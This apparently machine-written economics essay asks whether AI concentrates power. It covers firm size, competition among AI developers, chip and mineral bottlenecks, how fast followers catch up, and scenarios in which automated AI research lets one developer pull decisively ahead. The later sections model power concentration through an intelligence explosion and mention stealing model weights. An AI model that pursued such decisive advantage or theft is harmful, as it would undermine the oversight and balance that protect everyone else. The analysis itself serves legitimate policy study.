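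Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as centralisation, while Goldfarb suggests it could be the opposite. Within such a company, the one person needs nobody else's agreement. Across the economy, power would be more spread out if thousands of these companies replaced a few giants, but more concentrated if a few of them replaced thousands of ordinary employers.

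### A café chain run by copies of one system

Imagine a chain of 200 cafés that replaces every branch manager with a copy of the same AI system. The figures are invented:

| Yearly cost per café | Human manager | Copy of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's pay, or computing | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Supervision, and losses from managers' own aims | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Someone on site for emergencies, staff disputes and inspections | Included in pay | $40,000 |
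| Mistakes from missing local information | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $105,000 | $70,000 |

The copies don't exaggerate their staffing needs to look important, and when one learns something, the others can use it the same day. The owner still has to supervise them, because she can't write instructions for every situation and the system may misunderstand those she gives. The largest remaining cost is the person on site. That person will notice that roadworks have cut off the lunchtime trade before the sales data show it, and so has some of the old manager's knowledge and bargaining power. Capable robots could reduce this cost, but the law may still require a person to be responsible for food safety.

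The copies also make the same mistakes. If each human manager has an independent 5% chance each year of a blunder that costs $50,000, the chain loses $500,000 a year on average and almost never more than $1 million. If the copies always blunder together, the average loss is the same, but in one year out of twenty the chain loses $10 million.

An independent café owner can rent the same management system as the chain, so cheaper management doesn't by itself favour the chain. The chain does better only if membership is worth more to each café than it costs. Suppose bulk buying and shared data are worth $30,000 a year to each café, while head office costs $40,000 per café. The independents then do better. If AI cuts the cost of head office to $15,000, the chain does better. But if AI agents also let independents pool their orders and buy market data, membership might be worth only $10,000, and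 the independents would be ahead again.

### Has AI made firms larger or more centralised?

There is little evidence on whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, or whether industries that use more of it become more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave both questions to future research, and most of their own evidence concerns older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

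These cases show that computers can move decisions to the centre, but cheaper transport, mergers and imports also helped large retailers grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite more direct evidence that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. Such growth could let a few people control more of an economy without employing more of its workers.

Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson found in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024) that US firms that invested in AI grew faster, and that this growth was greatest among firms that were already large. Their data cover the 2010s, before language models were in wide use.

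Some newer evidence favours Goldfarb's side. He cites a 2025 experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI matched two-person teams without it at developing new ideas. Results from such small teams do not show that one person can replace a department. He also cites a 2025 study suggesting that Shopify, which provides small sellers with online shops, increased entrepreneurship among groups that had started fewer businesses.

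Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* reports a survey by the consultancy BCG in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. This could strengthen central control, but the survey didn't measure who makes decisions. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend tested a fuller transfer of authority by letting a language model run a small shop. The shop lost money, but the model was much weaker than those available in late 2026.

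Firms usually take time to reorganise after adopting a new technology, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) notes. Factories took decades to rearrange their machines after electric motors became available, so even a large effect of AI on the size of firms might not be visible yet.

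## Does the AI industry tend toward one firm?

Independent cafés can rent AI managers to compete with a chain, but only if someone offers them fair terms. A company that made all the capable AI could charge almost anything, or favour some customers over others. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found that AI developers were competing fiercely, but thought the economics of the business could eventually leave one of them in control of the market.

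### Why one supplier might be the cheapest

Developers train a general-purpose model once on an enormous body of text, spend much less to adapt it to each kind of work, and then pay for computing whenever someone uses the model. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that its GPT-4o model produced, a price Korinek and Vipra thought was close to the cost of running the model.

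High fixed costs and low running costs create economies of scale. A $1 billion training bill comes to $1,000 per customer if the model has a million customers, but only $10 if it has 100 million. AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday. A developer that sells to ten industries doesn't have to train a separate model for each.

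Newcomers face other obstacles in hiring and in gathering data. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a new company has to pay extra to attract them. Text has also become harder to collect. By 2024, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, while Google and Meta could train on material from their own platforms. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes more computing power.

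Spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over the fifteen years before Korinek and Vipra wrote. At that pace, a training run that cost $130 million in late 2023 would have cost almost $800 million by mid-2025. Grok-4's estimated cost of $480 million suggests slower growth, though few companies could afford even that. A newcomer with enough money could still enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI, Grok's developer, in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models.

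### A price war between two firms

Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion a year on training and produce equally good models. Running either model costs $2 per million tokens. Customers want 500 trillion tokens a year and will pay up to $6 per million. If both firms charge $6 and split the market evenly, each earns $4 per million tokens after running costs, or $1 billion a year, which just covers its training.

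But either firm could cut its price to $5.90, take every customer and earn $1.95 billion before training costs. Its rival would then go to $5.80, and so on down to $2. Neither has a reason to stop sooner, because it has already spent the training money and any sale above $2 recovers some of it. At $2, each firm loses the full $1 billion it spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to it, since many observers believed that leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

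A single firm in this market could make a profit of $1 billion a year by charging $6, or break even by charging $4. A second firm that foresaw the price war would therefore stay out, unless something weakened the competition.

Price competition is weaker when the products differ. Suppose half the customers would pay $6 for the first model but only $2 for the second, and the other half the reverse. To win over its rival's customers, a firm would have to charge less than $2, which is below its running cost. Both firms can therefore charge $6 and recover their training costs. Real models also differ, though less than this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering. Some customers will also pay a lot for a small improvement.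 When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, The Decoder described it as costing twice as much for a performance gain of only a few percent.

A shortage of computing capacity also discourages firms from cutting prices. If each firm has only enough chips to produce 250 trillion tokens a year, a firm that cuts its price attracts customers it can't serve. In 2025 AI chips were scarce because their makers could not get enough advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Firms may have more reason to cut prices if capacity grows faster than demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and better hardware and software get more out of each unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

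Investors may also accept years of losses in the hope that their firm will outlast its rivals and become a monopoly. This keeps several firms in business for a while. In the example, a firm with an even chance of outlasting its rival could lose $1 billion a year for five years and still break even on average, ignoring interest, if the survivor then earned $1 billion a year for ten years.

Some companies don't need to earn anything from their models. Meta gave away its early Llama models partly because it made its money from advertising. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's measure. Developers of closed models can therefore charge high prices only for what the free models cannot yet do.

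*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market like electricity, with several providers, near-commodity prices, and most of the benefit going to users. However, somebody would still have to pay for training at those prices. Electricity is also an ambiguous precedent, because many power stations compete, but one regulated company usually owns the wires in each area.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

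A town that doubles in size can usually support more bakeries. Whether the same is true of AI depends on what happens to fixed costs as the market grows. In one standard model of competition, customers spend a total of S, each of N identical firms earns S ÷ N² before fixed costs, and firms enter until this equals the fixed cost F. The number of firms is then

N = √(S ÷ F)

If customers spend $4 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost is $1 billion, the market can support two firms. If spending grows to $100 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, the market can support ten. But if the fixed cost also rises to $25 billion, the market can still support only two.

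The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why fixed costs might rise in this way. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, but spending more on it would not make better salt. A maker of branded food can keep attracting customers by spending more on advertising, and a technology company can do so by spending more on research. The larger the market, the more a firm gains by outspending the others, because a better product wins more sales. If ten AI developers shared a large market with similar models, one could spend far more on training and take customers from the other nine, who would have to match its spending or leave the market. In industries like this, the leading firms' share does not fall towards zero, however large the market becomes.

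Sutton's result gives only a minimum level of concentration, so it doesn't predict a single firm. The minimum also depends on whether a better product wins customers across the whole market. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton gave the example of flow meters, instruments that measure moving liquids and gases. Makers spend heavily on research, but many survive because a better meter of one type doesn't replace the other types. AI developers have less of this protection, since one improvement to a general-purpose model can help with many kinds of work. If the best model for writing software were poor at designing drugs, more developers could survive.

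High fixed costs can even keep firms in an industry. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers where unrecoverable costs were high relative to running costs. Once a plant is built, its owners will keep running it at prices too low to have justified building it. An AI developer will likewise keep selling a trained model. But a chemical plant lasts for decades and a model goes out of date within months, so a developer that cannot afford the next training run soon has little to sell.

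### Will customers all end up with the same supplier?

Search engines and social networks also began with many competitors losing money, but one or two survived in each market and became very profitable. Korinek and Vipra attribute this "tipping" to economies of scale and scope, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people use it), feedback from user data, and customers' reluctance to switch.

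AI models have economies of scale and scope, but their network effects are much weaker, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. Conversations with users provide training data but have not been the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can help the firm that is behind. A developer with one million conversations may learn a great deal from another million, while a developer with 500 million may learn almost nothing from them.

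Customers' reluctance to switch matters more. A company that builds a product on one developer's model gradually learns how to adapt that model cheaply, and may have to start again with another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically and finds that a developer has more trouble keeping a customer whose experience carries over to rival models. Common technical standards would therefore weaken the leader's hold. Korinek and Vipra add that a developer can use its best model to build the next one, an advantage that platforms did not have.

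A company can also strengthen its position by owning several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its Gemini models on them, and puts the models into Gmail and its office software. Such a company may harm competitors by refusing them chips, data or access to customers. But combining two stages can also lower prices. If a chip supplier and a model developer each add a 50% markup, a product that costs $100 to make sells for $225. A single company that did both and added 50% once would charge $150. Xu and colleagues find that combining stages also has a drawback for the company itself, because it commits to its own model when a rival's might be cheaper to adapt.

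Two acquisitions in 2026 show why competitors worry. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought the AI coding tool Cursor, which many customers used with other companies' models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*, 2026). The dominant seller of AI chips would then own the main site where developers share open-weight models. Nvidia promised to keep the site open, and it has a reason to, because it sells more chips if many companies run models than if one does. But it could still favor its own chips there over competitors' chips.

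Large companies have also absorbed smaller ones without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including its founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that these small developers gave up because the cost of staying at the frontier was rising so quickly.

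### The lead has changed hands many times

In 2023 it looked plausible that OpenAI would be the single winner, but its lead in model quality had narrowed by late 2024. In 2023 its GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's products based on GPT-4 together took 69% of spending on generative AI. Google was second with 7%. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time.

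Epoch AI's capabilities index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by the middle of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

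This record makes the competition look slightly wider than it is, because many of the changes were between models from the same company. Globaia, which counts from GPT-4 to a more recent date, found that the lead had passed between companies only 12 times. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The lead has moved among a few developers, and most of the industry has never held it.

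Some of the leads were also too small to mean much. Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 by one point over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In a table that Epoch AI later published, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Fable 5 had 161.0, with a margin of error of several points for each. The small gap between companies is better evidence of competition than the exact order at the top. In the same table, the best models from nine companies, five American and four Chinese, were within about 12 points of one another, which is less than the frontier now advances in a year.

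The leading models were still close in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index in September with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked only second on a separate index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026). Neither index would show a lead that a developer held through an unreleased model.

### Who is making the money?

OpenAI no longer has most of the revenue either, if reports based on unnamed sources are right. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put the company's annual rate at nearly $70 billion in September. In August, Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July, citing a single source. The two companies may count revenue differently, so the figures don't show which has more.

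Together they come to about $135 billion a year, about 45 times the $3 billion that Korinek and Vipra give for the whole generative AI market in 2023. If spending on a frontier training run had kept tripling each year, it would have grown about thirtyfold in the same period. Revenue may therefore have grown faster than the cost of a training run, which would help explain why several developers are still competing. But developers have other costs too, so this doesn't show that they make a profit.

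Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans further in July. With budgets this large, these companies can far outspend a newcomer. Much of the money goes into data centres that will last for years and that other customers will also use, so comparing it with one year of AI revenue makes the spending look more reckless than it is.

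Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all AI developers, took in $96.2 billion in the three months to late July 2026, more than OpenAI's reported revenue for a whole year. Nvidia can keep its prices high even while the developers compete with each other on price.

Nvidia has competition too, mostly from its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. This competition makes AI developers less dependent on Nvidia but favours those large enough to have their own chips.

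### Going up the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration at each stage of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Three firms with shares of 57%, 22% and 21% score 4,174. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

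Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score:

| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one provider) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
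| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Gallium is a metal used in some semiconductors. Its figure measures countries' shares rather than firms', which makes sense because the Chinese government decides who may export the metal.

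Akimitsu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures vary in quality. Official statistics support the gallium figure, but several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates. The figure for AI models is the weakest because it relies on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many different models, so its users are unusually willing to switch between them. Most ChatGPT users don't use OpenRouter. In April 2026 Claude still had far fewer users than ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported revenues were soon similar.

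Even a perfect measure of usage would not show how much market power a developer has. Cheap models can account for much of the use but little of the revenue. A company with a fifth of the market may be able to raise its prices if its customers have built their products around its model, while a company with a large share has little power over prices if customers can leave easily.

The production of frontier models is much more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu's concentration score is only about 500 when he treats each organisation as a separate supplier. When he groups them by nationality, the score is 5,539 in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, though the 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in his sample and American ones 68, so the many competing developers are mostly subject to one of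 two governments.

### How a cheap input can stop an industry

A supplier can use its position by raising the price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that raising the price is a weak threat for minerals, because the effect on a product's cost depends on the mineral's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, tripling its price would add only 0.2% to that cost, but a factory without gallium could not make the chip at all.

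These bottlenecks come mostly from investment, not geology. China holds 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite, and it has about 1% of the cobalt ore but refines 79% of the cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and plants outside China process plenty of that ore without recovering the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing plants could produce five times the world's current gallium output if their owners installed the equipment to recover it.

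Rebuilding such capacity takes years. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in one year. If that pace continued, a country that could buy no new chips for a year would see its share fall by more than half. But its existing chips would still work, so a cut-off would hurt a state with a large lead less than one trying to catch up.

Electricity is a bottleneck too, even though nobody has a monopoly on it. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. A company that has already secured power can therefore keep out competitors that have just as much money.

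### Several countries can say no

The companies and countries that control these bottlenecks have far more leverage than everyone else. Only a handful of the world's governments could stop the AI supply chain by withdrawing from it. By that measure, power over AI is highly concentrated.

But different countries control the bottlenecks. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC's most advanced factories, South Korea has the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory, the United States has the leading chip designers, and China refines the minerals. Each can withhold something the others need, so none can produce frontier AI hardware alone. A company that bought up one stage would still depend on the others.

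The United States can influence how some of these vetoes are used. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, have a light source made in San Diego, and the United States claims the right to restrict foreign products made with American technology. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019. When the United States can get the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, the supply chain has closer to two independent vetoes than five.

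The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. The Trump administration loosened the rules in the winter of 2025–26 by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but tightened them again in November 2026. Enforcement is imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

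China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, after which gallium prices outside China rose sharply. In April 2025 it added licences for seven rare-earth metals, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to stop work for lack of magnets. Under a truce that autumn, China suspended the ban on gallium and germanium sales until 27 November 2026 and a wider set of rare-earth controls until 10 November 2026, but kept the original licence requirements.

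Each use of a veto also weakens it. American export controls have led China to spend heavily on its own chip industry, and Chinese export controls have prompted gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece and several other countries. If both efforts succeed, the United States and China will each be harder to stop, and smaller countries such as the Netherlands will lose some of their leverage.

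## How fast do followers catch up, and could automated research stop them?

Governments can restrict chip sales, but stopping ideas from spreading is much harder. AI developers have rarely kept a technique to themselves for long, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But if the leader's AI systems did AI research much faster than people can, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close.

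### How rivals copy one another

Developers learn a lot from what others publish. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading developers publish less today, but their researchers still talk to friends at other companies and take what they know with them when they change jobs. Hiring doesn't especially favour followers, because the richest companies can outbid them. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at China's DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

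Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI explained little about how it had trained o1, but several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a tenth as much computation as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Earlier, academics had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

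A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. Smaller copies lose more of that ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

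Theft could be quicker than any of these. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Someone who stole a model's trained parameters would have the finished model without having to train it. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and a stolen model goes out of date. But if the model could do AI research, the thief could use it to improve their own systems.

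Epoch AI doubts that legal copying and distillation can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a follower that knew exactly how a new model worked might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader can copy followers too, especially if they publish their models. Distillation probably helps followers most, perhaps cutting the computation they need by a factor of several, but the evidence is thin.

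### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models measures general ability, averaged from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on the capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the best model was not clearly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must outscore the older model rather than just come within the margin of error. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open-weight models have not been steadily catching up.

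In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. Both also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier even when it was new. The overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

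Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes two longer lags from the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI also compared countries and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
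| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The general figures probably understate how far behind followers are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The index also omits the leaders' unreleased models.

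These lags also show how old a closed model the follower can match, not how long it will take to match the newest one. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and nobody yet knew how long followers would take to repeat them.

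A lag also matters less once the follower's model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### The falling cost of matching an old model

A follower can often match an old model for less than the leader paid, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly that computation falls. The table applies them to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming the price of computing stays the same.

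| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | $67 million | $44 million |
| Main training run, frontier models | 2.5-fold | $40 million | $16 million |
| Main training run, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | $29 million | $8 million |
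| All stages of training, a newer estimate | 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million |

The estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things and partly because developers have disclosed little since 2024 about the computation behind their models.

If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would need about two years to catch up with that model. Some followers have been much quicker. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had less than six months earlier. By rough estimates, training it took about one eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5. Better algorithms alone can't easily explain such a large reduction in so little time. Moonshot may have saved computation by distilling other models, or tuned Kimi to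 the tests in the index, and the estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong.

Followers' models can also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it automates its research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have in 40 months at the old pace. That is the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best models of July 2026.

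By the calendar, the follower is still only four months behind. If it now automates its own research and also speeds up tenfold, it will reach the leader's current level in another four months. It closes the gap only if the leader slows down in the meantime. The table shows what happens if progress stops at a ceiling 60 months beyond the point of automation, with progress measured in months at the old pace:

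| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The follower catches up after ten months, but for about six of them it is at least 20 months of progress behind. The leader would have to make its advantage permanent in that time.

Without a ceiling, the gap might never close. If the leader's pace starts at ten times the old one and doubles every two months, and a follower takes the same path four months later, the gap keeps doubling too. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the follower is 60 months behind at month 4, 120 at month 6 and 240 at month 8.

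The example assumes that the follower keeps its old pace until it automates its research. Some of that pace comes from copying, so a leader that stopped publishing and selling its best models could slow the follower down. A theft or a well-informed new employee could speed it up.

### What determines how far the leader gets?

Forethought has studied a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

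Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Research then goes twice as fast, but the next doubling requires more work. If r is 2, it requires 1.4 times as much work and takes 2.8 months, and the one after takes 2 months. If r is 0.5, it requires four times as much work and takes 8 months, and the one after takes 16. If r is 1, every doubling takes four months. With r below 1, the leader would slow down and followers would catch up, even without a hard ceiling.

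Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The tenfold pace in the example is therefore at the edge of what they consider likely, although in the example it has to last only a few months. Both probabilities depend heavily on their judgement about values that nobody has measured.

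Making research on algorithms ten times faster might not make AI as a whole improve ten times faster, because better models have also come from bigger training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives yearly growth rates of 4.5-fold for training computation and threefold for algorithms. At those rates, algorithms supply about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress sped up tenfold while computation grew as before, the total would grow about 4.8 times as fast, so four months would bring about 19 months' worth of progress instead of the 40 that a tenfold overall speedup would bring.

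Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments, an AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only double the project's speed. But better researchers might need fewer experiments because they would choose them better. An attempt to measure how far skilled labour can replace computing in AI research was inconclusive.

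An acceleration could also be real but brief. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Training also has several parts, and AI may speed up only some of them. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further work on the cheaper process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and think AI will help most with work that is easy to check.

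For the same reason, a leader might get much better at improving algorithms without gaining much in other fields. Its systems could become very good at cutting the cost of training but lack the data to get much better at running a factory or planning a military campaign. A rival might then be years behind on tests of AI research but only months behind in the abilities that matter for power.

The type of acceleration also affects how many others share in it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish an explosion driven by software alone, one that also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion in which AI also expands chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because a developer could achieve one with the chips it already had. A full-stack explosion would involve many countries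 and industries, including the chip and equipment makers that can already disrupt the supply chain.

### Has automated research sped up progress yet?

AI now does a substantial part of the work at leading developers. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI was speeding up its work but could not yet design a successor by itself. Three months later, it announced that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

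Anthropic has nevertheless not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If staff time were the only limit, and the work Claude led took none of it, people would have 74% of the work left and would finish about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead 90% of the work for a tenfold speed-up. The speed-up might be larger than these estimates if Claude also took on projects that Anthropic would otherwise never have attempted.

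Other measures show larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. By mid-2026 each Anthropic engineer was adding roughly eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about four times for its own staff, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Leading models now beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail at most complex debugging.

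Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more staff or computing power. The test multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

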